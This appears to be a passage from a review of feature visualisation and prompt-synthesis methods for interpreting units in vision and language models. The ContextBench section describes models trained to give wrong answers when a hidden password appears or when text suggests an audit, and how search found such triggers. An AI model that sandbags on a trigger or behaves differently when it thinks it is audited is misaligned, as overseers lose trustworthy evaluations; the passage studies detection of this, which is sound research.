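For feature inversion, discreteness helps. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models give different activations to different texts. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two texts with the same activations, and their algorithm recovers the exact input from the hidden activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the problem has a single correct answer, and the only difficulty is computing it efficiently.

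In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at one position depend only on the tokens up to that position. A program can therefore try every possible first token until one reproduces the activations, then every possible second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of ten tokens, this takes at most 500,000 trials, compared with $50{,}000^{10}$ for trying every possible ten-token text.

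Inversion is also less informative when it recovers the input exactly. If a layer has lost no information, the reconstructions don't differ, and a perfect reconstruction doesn't show which words the model uses.

Bäuerle and Wexler's imperfect reconstructions from BERT are more suggestive. They recorded a layer's activations for one sentence, then started from a random sentence and searched for words that reproduced those activations. This worked best for early layers. In later ones, "for", "and" and the commas were replaced by seemingly random words, while "duties" became "interests" and "sites" became "venues". Bäuerle and Wexler infer that BERT keeps the meaning and gives less weight to the connecting words. That is plausible, but the layer's activations may have determined some of the original words even though the search failed to find them.

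### Early attempts to maximise a neuron with words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, let the search blend words first and choose between them later. Each position in the text has a score $s_v$ for every word $v$ in the vocabulary, and the network receives the average of all the embeddings with weights

$$p_v = \frac{e^{(s_v + g_v)/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{(s_u + g_u)/\tau}}$$

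Here $g_v$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature, which the program gradually lowers. This is the Gumbel-softmax that *DEXTER* later used for image prompts. Without the noise, two words with scores of 2 and 1 would get weights of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first word would get more than 99.99%, so the blend is almost a single word.

They tested the method on a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the network predicted the next word of a caption, and the other half predicted visual features of the picture. The five-word texts produced with the Gumbel-softmax activated the neurons significantly more than the best five-word pieces of real captions. For one neuron in the visual half, the best piece of a caption was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. The Gumbel-softmax text "fangs calzone raspberries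 sandwhich pizzas" reached 64.5 (the misspelling is in the network's dictionary).

Text has the same bird-and-branch problem. Real captions nearly always contain words like "a" and "and", so a search through captions can't show whether a neuron depends on them. The synthetic texts for the visual half rarely contained these words. In the other half, a neuron that predicts "umbrella" responded most to a text ending in "raincoat under an", so the grammar just before the predicted word did seem to matter there. The captions for a "race" neuron were about horses, while its synthetic text also mentioned motorcycles.

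However, a reader of the pizza text has to decide that the food is meaningful and the fangs are not. Poerner and colleagues measured activation and gave their own reading of the texts, but didn't test whether others would read them the same way.

The method worked much less well on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, but the search often ended with a lower activation. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence turned into gibberish. In a different run, they let the search change only one word. "Hands" would have activated the neuron most, but it had a very low weight in the blend. As the temperature fell, the search dropped it, leaving the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

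### Swapping one token at a time

Thompson and colleagues gave up blending and searched over real tokens. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses derivatives only to suggest which swaps are worth trying. If $g$ is the derivative of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position, the estimated effect of a swap is

$$\Delta f \approx g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

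For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, $g$ is (2, −1), the current token's embedding is (1, 1) and a candidate's is (2, 0). The swap changes the embedding by (1, −1), so the estimated gain is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. One backward pass gives such an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The estimate is rough, because a swap is a large step and the derivative is only accurate for small ones. So the program uses it to shortlist candidates, then runs the model to get their true activations.

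Maximising activation alone produces gibberish, so EPO also rewards fluency:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The cross-entropy is the average of these logarithms with the sign reversed, and it is low for predictable text. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the cross-entropy. Pieces of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens each time.

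Nobody knows in advance how much fluency to require for a given unit, so EPO uses eight values of $\lambda$ at once, from 0.1 to 10. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. It makes 32 variants of each prompt, each replacing one token with one of the 512 shortlisted for that position. It then keeps the best variant for each $\lambda$ and repeats the process 300 times. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one of the prompts to escape local optima. The result is a trade-off curve that runs from predictable text with weak activation to gibberish with strong activation.

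These prompts are from the curve for one neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model:

| Activation | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 25 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best. |
| 2.27 | 29 | wont get it. I think Jace is the best m |
| 3.02 | 62 | wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m |
| 4.59 | 1,559 | selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m |

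The first two prompts differ only in the last token, so the "m" clearly matters. But the "m" could be the start of a longer word, and the neuron's response may also depend on the praise or prediction before it. These prompts don't settle either point, and the fluent ones are no clearer than the last one.

A neuron in layer 10 was easier to interpret. Across 60 runs, the prompts that activated it most strongly nearly all contained a phrase like "for example" or "i.e.". It also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo", to the misspelling "exmaple", and to rare doubled phrases like "ie for example". A dataset search would need an enormous corpus to find some of these. But the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start, so a single run could have missed the pattern. Many unrelated prompts also produced activations up to about 5.

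For a neuron in layer 3, the search found inputs that activated it more strongly than any text in the dataset, but the neuron's behaviour remained unclear. It seemed to respond to words like "modules" and "nodal", to list numbers like "1:", and to "depending".

Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of real text, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values when it could produce any text. When they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average for real text, the dataset search did slightly better. At least for random directions, EPO's advantage came from text people would be unlikely to write.

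Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, applied EPO to sparse autoencoder latents in two small language models. The prompts mostly matched what they expected from the dataset examples. They had first thought one latent was about something being prohibited, but its synthetic prompts were more about meetings, so they decided they had probably been wrong. For a latent that responds to "quite", some of the strongest prompts were little more than that word repeated many times, so the researchers showed weaker, more readable ones instead.

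### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that write or edit text to activate a latent or change a model's output. Its current version has 205 sparse autoencoder latents, 500 story tasks and ten models with planted behaviours. The detailed results for latents cover the 102 from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Graham and colleagues chose latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they activate on one token or across a passage.

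They also added two versions of EPO. EPO-Assist regularly asks GPT-4o, a large language model, for more natural variants of the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has another language model rewrite most of the rest. As with image generators, some of what a reader sees may come from the helper model.

The table shows how often each method reached a higher peak activation than an alternative, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9:

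| Method | Against dataset examples | Against GPT-4o | Against standard EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EPO | 95.9% | 97.3% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% | 60.0% |
| Gradient swaps without a fluency term | 68.8% | 82.1% | 6.3% |

This looks like a much better result for synthesis than Thompson and colleagues' comparison on random directions. But the two studies use different models, targets and text lengths, and they also define acceptable text differently. A cross-entropy limit of 6 is a perplexity of about 400, and a limit of 9 is about 8,100. The line about poker and JLO would count as acceptable under the looser limit. The advantage also shrinks when texts are scored by their average activation instead of their peak. Standard EPO then beat the dataset examples on 67% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting did so on only 50%.

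In some cases the synthetic texts did correct a misleading description. Working from an automatically generated description in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, GPT-4o wrote texts that barely activated the latent. Texts from the EPO methods showed that it mostly responds to the number "1". For another latent, the dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but the EPO methods got higher activations with famous people from the past.

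In the story tasks, EPO has to rewrite one sentence so that the model predicts a different word later. In a story about a healthcare plan, the goal is to make "rash" more likely than "sound". EPO wrote a nearly meaningless sentence about shingles and fever, which made the medical sense of "rash" more likely. In a sample of 20 stories, it simply inserted the target word eight times. A high score therefore doesn't mean the text reveals anything interesting about the model.

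For some of the planted behaviours, Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password. The search had to find the password by making wrong answers more likely. EPO found a one-word password in 5.1% of cases and never found a two- or three-word password. Part of a password has no effect on the answers, so the search gets no signal until it has the whole phrase.

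Another model answered wrongly when a text suggested that it was being audited, and EPO never found such a text either. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe on examples of these texts to find an internal direction that detects them. When EPO maximised that direction, the resulting texts produced wrong answers nearly every time. So the search can work well with a good internal target, but finding this one required examples of the texts the search was meant to find.

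### ADAPT and its three raters

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested how well the derivatives suggest token swaps. It took prompts from earlier searches and tried 64 swaps that the derivatives recommended, plus 64 that the model's own next-token predictions suggested. Among the recommended swaps, those that raised the activation were almost as likely to rank low as high, though the biggest gains were more often near the top. The derivatives also undervalued many of the good swaps that the predictions suggested. This is more direct evidence than the early failed attempts that discreteness is the problem.

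ADAPT therefore relies less on gradients. It first builds several prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the prompts that activate the latent most. Then it alternates at random between swaps based on gradients and swaps based on the model's predictions. It also maintains three separate groups of prompts so they don't all become versions of the same prompt.

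ADAPT reached a higher activation than gradient swaps alone on 70.4% of 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, and a higher activation than EPO on 78.6%. The comparison with EPO is somewhat unfair, as Cardoso and colleagues partly acknowledge. Much of EPO's search goes toward fluent variants, which don't improve its score when only activation counts, while the gradient-swap baseline had six independent attempts.

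Three raters, one of them an author, then judged whether they could see a pattern in the prompts. For 60 latents, they rated prompts from gradient swaps, gradient swaps with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Agreement between raters was 0.65 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than the others. For plain gradient swaps, ratings correlated with activation at 0.645, so prompts with higher activation tended to be easier to interpret.

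That correlation may be somewhat higher than it would be for typical latents, because including more extreme cases tends to raise a correlation. Cardoso and colleagues chose 50 latents with an emphasis on hard ones, then added ten for which the search had beaten the best dataset example. A more serious problem is that the raters saw the dataset examples and the authors' explanation of each latent, so they were judging whether a prompt matched a known answer. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets will easily notice "magnetism" in a string of fragments, but might not otherwise have picked it out as the important word.

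Readers of synthetic text face much the same problem as viewers of synthetic images. They have to decide which parts of the input matter and how general the pattern is, and they can't tell either from the activation alone.

### Does fluency help?

Thompson and colleagues include fluency to keep the prompts readable, and report that measuring it with a larger language model made the prompts easier for people to understand. Cardoso and colleagues found that adding a fluency penalty to gradient swaps didn't significantly change the ratings, and that stronger penalties lowered the activation. They argue that fluency matters less when the target is a specific latent, because the search already targets the right place in the network.

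The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Thompson and colleagues rely on their own reading of the prompts rather than a rater study. Cardoso and colleagues ran a rater study, but they tested only one penalty strength, and their raters already had the explanation and so needed the least help from grammar. Fluency might still help someone who has to work out the explanation from the prompts. ADAPT also uses a fluency penalty, mostly in the later rounds, so its better ratings aren't evidence that fluency is unnecessary.

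Whether fluent text is more useful than fragments probably also depends on the latent. If a latent responds to a single word, that word is enough, and a reader may mistake the fluent text around it for part of the pattern. But a string of fragments may not show a topic or grammatical construction that a latent responds to.

It is also unclear whether the cross-entropy penalty measures readability. Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 texts, and the ratings followed cross-entropy closely (a rank correlation of 0.94). But the texts ranged from GPT-4o's prose to EPO's fragments, and a strong correlation is easier to get over such a wide range. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find prompts that make a model less prone to habits such as agreeing with whatever the user says.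 The most effective prompts were often fragmented, incoherent or in several languages. Saini and colleagues therefore treat cross-entropy only as a measure of how close a prompt is to the model's training text, not of how readable it is.

Shabalin and colleagues saw this difference clearly when one of their models assigned high probability to odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the very start of a text, so the fluency penalty favoured prompts that began with them. The team fixed this by putting the model's usual chat formatting in front of the prompt.

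### Dataset search is still the standard

Cardoso and colleagues describe dataset search as the standard approach for language models, mainly because it takes less computation. One pass over a corpus can record the strongest examples for thousands of latents at once, while synthesis needs a separate search for each. A Gemma 2 2B autoencoder has 16,384 latents in one layer. At about 80 seconds per search, covering them would take 15 days on one graphics processor, and covering all 26 layers would take more than a year. Shabalin and colleagues also recommend EPO for studying individual latents, not for cataloguing many.

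The results of dataset search depend on the dataset chosen, for text as for photographs. Baeumel and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which BERT neurons seemed to encode a clear concept in the top sentences from one dataset and an unrelated concept in those from another. A synthetic prompt doesn't depend on a particular corpus in this way, so it can be a useful check on an explanation already drawn from real text.

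Researchers can also use synthesis to look for combinations that a corpus is unlikely to contain. Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that activate two latents at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets. They found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which fits both because Tony Stark is a character in the films. But this doesn't work for every pair, because two latents that each respond only to their own particular word can't both be strongly active on the same token.

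## Case studies of single units

The best-known conclusion from synthetic images is that a classifier builds its features in a particular order. When Google announced *Feature Visualization* in 2017, it described GoogLeNet as detecting edges first, then using edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects. The pictures mostly fit this description. Pictures for early layers look like textures, and pictures for later layers contain wheels, dog snouts and turtle shells.

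In the layer-by-layer notes in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the progression from textures to objects is clearer in the middle of the network than at its end. Layers 3a and 3b show small local textures, dog eyes and birds appear in 4a, and houses and dogs on leashes appear in 4c. But texture units still appear in 4e, including one for ice cream and bread. Another unit in 4e responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments, and another to both satellite dishes and sombreros. In 5b, the last layer in the appendix, the pictures are "mostly nonsensical collages".

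Nearly all of this depends on people looking at pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert picked a few units from each layer and named what they saw in the pictures. Part of the order of features across layers also follows from the architecture. An early unit's receptive field is too small to contain a whole dog, and almost anything looks like a texture when it is repeated across a channel's picture.

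The weights give firmer evidence for the step from parts to objects. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied a car unit in layer 4c of the same network, which they call InceptionV1. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. They also followed the units for dog heads through four layers and found separate paths for left-facing and right-facing heads. The two paths inhibit each other and then join in units that respond to both directions. A network that only detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts wouldn't need two paths. Anyone can check these weights, although the labels "wheel" and "window" for the earlier units still come partly from pictures.

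### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in layer 3b. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Each neuron responds to curves in one orientation, and together the ten cover nearly every orientation. Curves were a good choice for persuading sceptics because they are easy to draw and the layer is shallow enough to trace its connections back to the pixels.

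The synthetic images for curve detectors always show curves, even with a diversity term. Olah and colleagues say that this establishes a causal link between curves and the neurons' activation, since the search added everything in the image to raise that activation. Their claim is a little too strong, because the regularisers also shape the image. But there is a lot of other evidence that these neurons detect curves.

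Much of that evidence concerns neuron 379, which is active in only 11% of cases. The photographs that activate it most contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it weakly contain curves that are too flat or slightly tilted. Many of the top photographs are of clocks, so a viewer might have taken it for a clock detector. To rule this out, Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each unit in the previous layer had contributed to the activation and computed images for those contributions. These images showed the curves in each photograph.

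Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Photographs that activated the neuron strongly nearly always contained a curve. But strong activations are very rare, and most of the photographs that Cammarata labelled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all.

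The team therefore measured how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 for each of ninety photographs and 30 for each of three others, both groups contribute 90 to the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output.

The other 45% comes from photographs that Cammarata had put in neither category. The paper attributes this share to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. After hundreds of photographs, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and couldn't tell faint curves from illusions. The images of the neuron's inputs showed subtle curves in many of the disputed photographs, and the paper suggests that the neuron is better at finding curves than a person. That may be true, but the claim is hard to refute if every disagreement between the network and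 the person is counted in the network's favor.

Drawn curves avoid this problem, because the researcher knows exactly what is in the image. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves with different orientations and curvatures, and the best ones activated neuron 379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The activation rose as they gradually rounded a sharp corner into an arc, and the curve's colour hardly affected it. They also rotated photographs and plotted each neuron's activation against the angle. Each of these tuning curves had a bell-shaped bump around one orientation, and as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose.

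The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the synthetic images don't reveal.

The weights also fit this interpretation. Olah and colleagues found that a curve detector in layer 3b has strong positive weights from earlier, simpler curve detectors, arranged along an arc, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Later units for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors in the expected way.

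Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a replacement for the original neurons by setting the weights of a small network by hand, according to their understanding of the algorithm. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals do, across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-built version handles colours and textures less well. This is probably the most demanding of the tests, because weights based on a vague or mistaken idea of how the neurons work are unlikely to function, whereas looking at some pictures may not reveal the problem.

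Most people would expect to find curve detectors in a vision system, so researchers may have seen them because they were looking for them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that is harder to explain this way. These neurons respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues found them confusing at first, but later concluded that they help detect the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background.

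### Units that one picture misrepresents

Unit 55 in layer 4e, mentioned in the introduction, responds to both cats and cars. Its synthetic images show a coherent cat's head, whiskers included, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore reject the explanation that the unit responds to something cats and cars share, such as a resemblance between a cat's eyes and headlights. A shared detail would not require the cat's head or the car parts. The diversity term was needed to bring out both, and a single picture would have suggested a simpler unit.

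*Zoom In* offers an explanation for mixtures like this. The car unit in layer 4c responds only to cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it lets the network store more features than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Superposition makes the weights much harder to interpret, because if two connected neurons each respond to five things, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

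Goh and colleagues mainly studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One of its neurons responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and images of the written word "spider". Unlike cats and cars, these all relate to one subject, but they look very different. An ordinary search tends to mix them into a nonsensical image or show only one kind.

Goh and colleagues steered the search for synthetic inputs towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text, using a small classifier trained to recognise the theme from the activations in an earlier layer. The resulting images are much clearer, but because the researcher chose the theme, a face in a face-themed image isn't evidence that the unit responds more to faces than to text.

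Researchers labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. Pictures of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. Images related to black and gay rights seemed to push the activation below zero, but the sample contained only four of them. The researchers then took the top ten image-search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", without checking the activations first, and found that these images reliably lowered the activation by about three to six standard deviations. Activation maximisation couldn't have revealed this, because it only searches for inputs that raise the activation.

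The neurons also led to predictions about the model's behaviour. One neuron responds both to piggy banks and to dollar signs, so dollar signs written across a photograph of something else might make a classifier built on CLIP label it "piggy bank". This worked for 36.4% of 1,000 photographs. Writing the word "trash" across photographs changed the label to "waste container" 95.4% of the time. In both cases the text changed less than 8% of the pixels.

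### Latents in diffusion models

More recent case studies often examine sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons, and some look at image generators instead of classifiers. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximisation to one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A latent in a diffusion model may do different things early and late in denoising, so they counted how often each latent was among the 20 most active at each time step, chose up to three peaks, and computed separate images for each peak.

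The synthetic images for latent 10331 showed clear human figures at two of its three peaks, and its dataset examples also contained people. At the third peak the images were nearly blank and looked much like the starting image, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 and 3.4 at the other two. A researcher who had tried only the third peak would probably have called the latent uninterpretable. It isn't clear whether the latent responds to something else at that stage or the search failed. Oddly, the activation of 6.7 came from the peak at which the latent was least often among the most active.

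Latent 9984 is better evidence that synthetic images are useful. At all its peaks, the search produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset examples shared a diagonal layout but no object or texture, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski say the layout is hard to notice from the examples alone. The strokes probably didn't come from the search's starting images. Those were made by amplifying the latent while the model generated a picture, and pictures made this way showed no consistent diagonals. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the latent by eye. An obvious next step would be to draw strokes at other angles and see whether the activation falls, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves.

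They also compared latents with single channels of the same layer. One channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, even though its activation reached 14.3, far above its usual 3 to 5. This supports the idea that latents are easier to interpret, but they tuned the search separately for latents and channels, choosing the settings that looked best. For one latent, stronger random transformations turned a muddy texture into something like cables. The dataset examples contained similar structures, so the cables are probably genuine.

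Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, relied more on interventions. They inspected about 2,000 features of FLUX.1, a newer image generator, and traced which earlier features contributed to the ones that interested them. They then scaled features up or down while the model generated an image. In ten experiments, annotators compared images made with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which, and chose from preset answers. When the aim was to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour, changing the traced features worked more often than changing the target feature alone. Mazur and colleagues decided which explanations to keep before testing them, so they weren't simply selecting the successes.

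### Synthetic images for living neurons

In 2019, the groups of Pouya Bashivan, Carlos Ponce and Edgar Walker applied activation maximisation to living neurons by showing animals synthetic images. Researchers cannot read a brain's weights, so they cannot compute the derivatives they would use with an artificial network. Bashivan's group, working with monkeys, and Walker's group, working with mice, therefore fitted artificial networks to the recorded responses of neurons in the visual cortex, computed images that maximised the predicted response, and showed those images to the animals. Ponce's group did not model the neurons. They showed a monkey images from a generator while recording from its brain, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the generator's input codes whose images made the neuron fire most.

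Bashivan's images made the targeted sites in the monkeys fire above their naturally occurring levels. The mouse neurons responded significantly more to Walker's computed images than to control images. Some of the images Ponce's group evolved resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, while others did not fit any familiar category.

Bashivan's and Walker's experiments tested the images on real neurons, a check that isn't available for GoogLeNet's pictures. If the search had only exploited quirks of the fitted network, as it does with fooling images, we wouldn't expect real neurons to respond. The higher firing rates therefore show that the images captured something about the neurons themselves, but not that a person would describe the images correctly.

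The synthetic images for curve detectors contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues call "combing" and can't fully explain. They mention a team that ran a similar search on a neuron in visual area V4 of a macaque and found that one of its strongest stimuli was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards. Cammarata and colleagues describe this as weak evidence that combing also occurs in brains.

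### Intuition and falsifiable claims

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that research of this kind relies too much on intuition. A vivid picture can make viewers feel that they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. It also encourages them to assume that the picture represents a neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a clearly defined function, and that the neuron is representative of the whole network.

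Saliency maps are a cautionary example. Researchers replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still gave nearly the same map. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, but they looked sensible because edges stand out to people.

Much of Leavitt and Morcos's evidence about single units concerns class selectivity, or how much a unit's activation differs between classes. In several experiments, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others, although the results were mixed. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and these performed as well as ordinary networks or better. So a unit can look meaningful without being important. But these experiments don't directly test what curve detectors do, because they concern selectivity for classes rather than for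 curves.

Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment to test whether selective neurons matter to a network. If they do, removing neurons that respond to curves should make the network worse at recognising round objects, and removing more selective neurons should cause a greater loss. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons. They contrast this with the claim that a selective neuron exists, which is technically falsifiable but weak.

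Olah and colleagues had made a case for falsifiability seven months earlier, arguing that a person who understands a small circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The drawn curves and the hand-built network are tests of this sort, and either could have failed. But none of the seven arguments for curve detectors in *Zoom In* measures how much accuracy the network loses without them. The evidence is therefore much stronger on what these neurons respond to than on how much the network depends on them.

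*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that to help fix a model, a claim also needs a stable unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for failure.

Researchers make many feature visualisations before stating a hypothesis. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems relates this to psychology's distinction between exploring data and testing a prediction fixed in advance. Feature visualisation has no tradition of fixing the procedure beforehand, so its pictures can suggest what a unit responds to but can't confirm it.

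The danger of mislabelling a feature is greater when the researcher has named it beforehand. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find directions in a ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object. They then trained a second set of probes without any examples of the target object. For "horse", the positive examples were pictures without horses that the first probe had mistaken for horses. The second set still reached 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. A researcher could easily label such a direction "horse" and never check. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend feature visualisation as one way to expose a wrong label, although the pictures it produces can also mislead people.

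### How typical is the chosen unit?

Even a perfect case study of one unit provides little evidence about the others. Researchers usually choose units that they expect to understand, and the thorough work on curve detectors covers ten neurons in a single layer. Olah and colleagues write that, after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believe most neurons or directions are understandable. They have also seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they call their evidence for similar features across networks anecdotal.

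Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 64% to 88%. The sample is more informative than hand-picked examples, but it covers only one layer, and the researchers judged the neurons themselves. They also had difficulty getting feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they couldn't identify.

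A network can also have abilities that don't correspond to any single unit. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood. OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. They think the activations encode this information, perhaps as a direction or in a more complicated form, so even a complete set of pictures of CLIP's neurons could miss it.

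## Experiments on what people learn from synthetic images

In most of the case studies, the people who named a unit had also computed its pictures. To test whether the pictures help anyone else, researchers can show them to viewers, ask a question about the unit, and count the correct answers. In a forced-choice task, the viewer must pick one of a fixed number of answers, so the researchers know what score guessing would give. Borowski and colleagues were the first to test people this way on hidden units. Their participants learned something from synthetic images, but more from ordinary photographs.

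### One trial

Participants see two photographs in the middle of the screen. One side shows nine reference images that activate a certain unit strongly, and the other shows nine that push its activation as low as possible. Participants have to decide which of the two photographs also activates the unit strongly, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. For example, if the first group of references is full of dog snouts and the second shows people, the terrier is the obvious choice over the bride when those are the two photographs.

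Some trials use synthetic images as references, some use dataset examples, and some have no references. The two photographs in the middle are always real. Participants choose a photograph and show how confident they are by clicking a number from 1 to 3, and then see the correct answer.

Borowski and colleagues made the synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*, including the diversity term. They made the low-activation images the same way, but minimized the unit's activation instead of maximizing it. To choose the two photographs, they ranked 50,000 ImageNet images by how strongly each activated the unit, then took one from the top 110 and the other from the bottom 20. They made the task as easy as possible, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on how much the references help than to a typical value.

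### Photographs help more

The first experiment tested ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, on 45 units from nine layers of GoogLeNet. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without references. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

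The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and used 80 units. It also varied the number of reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the main comparison online with 260 crowd workers, half of whom saw synthetic images and half photographs.

| Experiment | References per trial | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 9 high, 9 low | 82% | 92% |
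| Second laboratory experiment | 9 high, 9 low | 72% | 91% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 1 high | 65% | 73% |
| Online repetition | 9 high, 9 low | 65% | 84% |

Viewers scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images every time, by 8 to 19 percentage points. The score for photographs hardly changed between the two laboratory experiments, but the score for synthetic images fell by ten points, so 82% is at the high end of the range for synthetic images. The single-image result matters because articles often show one synthetic image per unit. A viewer who sees only that image is right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by guessing.

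Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than laypeople, but found no significant difference. They also compared units that people had picked for their clear pictures with units chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference alone, but it was when they analysed both kinds together (p = 0.035), so picking units by hand may have a small effect. The experiment had only nine hand-picked units and ten participants, too few to measure this effect precisely. Still, the result makes it less likely that published pictures are useful only because researchers chose exceptional units.

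Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For one unit in layer 4d, only four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. For a unit in layer 5b, the numbers were reversed. Units were easy when the references showed clear object parts or shapes, and hard when they were very varied or had something in common with both photographs. In some trials, Borowski and colleagues could not tell how participants had found the right answer.

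Participants also rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, how well the synthetic images for three units explained photographs that activated the same units. Their ratings varied widely and averaged near zero, even though all three units came from the hand-picked set. A few participants found the synthetic images exhausting to look at, and four said that their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful study.

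The synthetic reference images activated their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, and this difference is hard to remove. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search early to match the photographs' activations, the synthetic images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable.

### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

One objection is that photographs make better references here because the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. They add that if synthetic images show more precisely what a unit responds to, as supporters claim, those images should also help people predict the unit's response to photographs.

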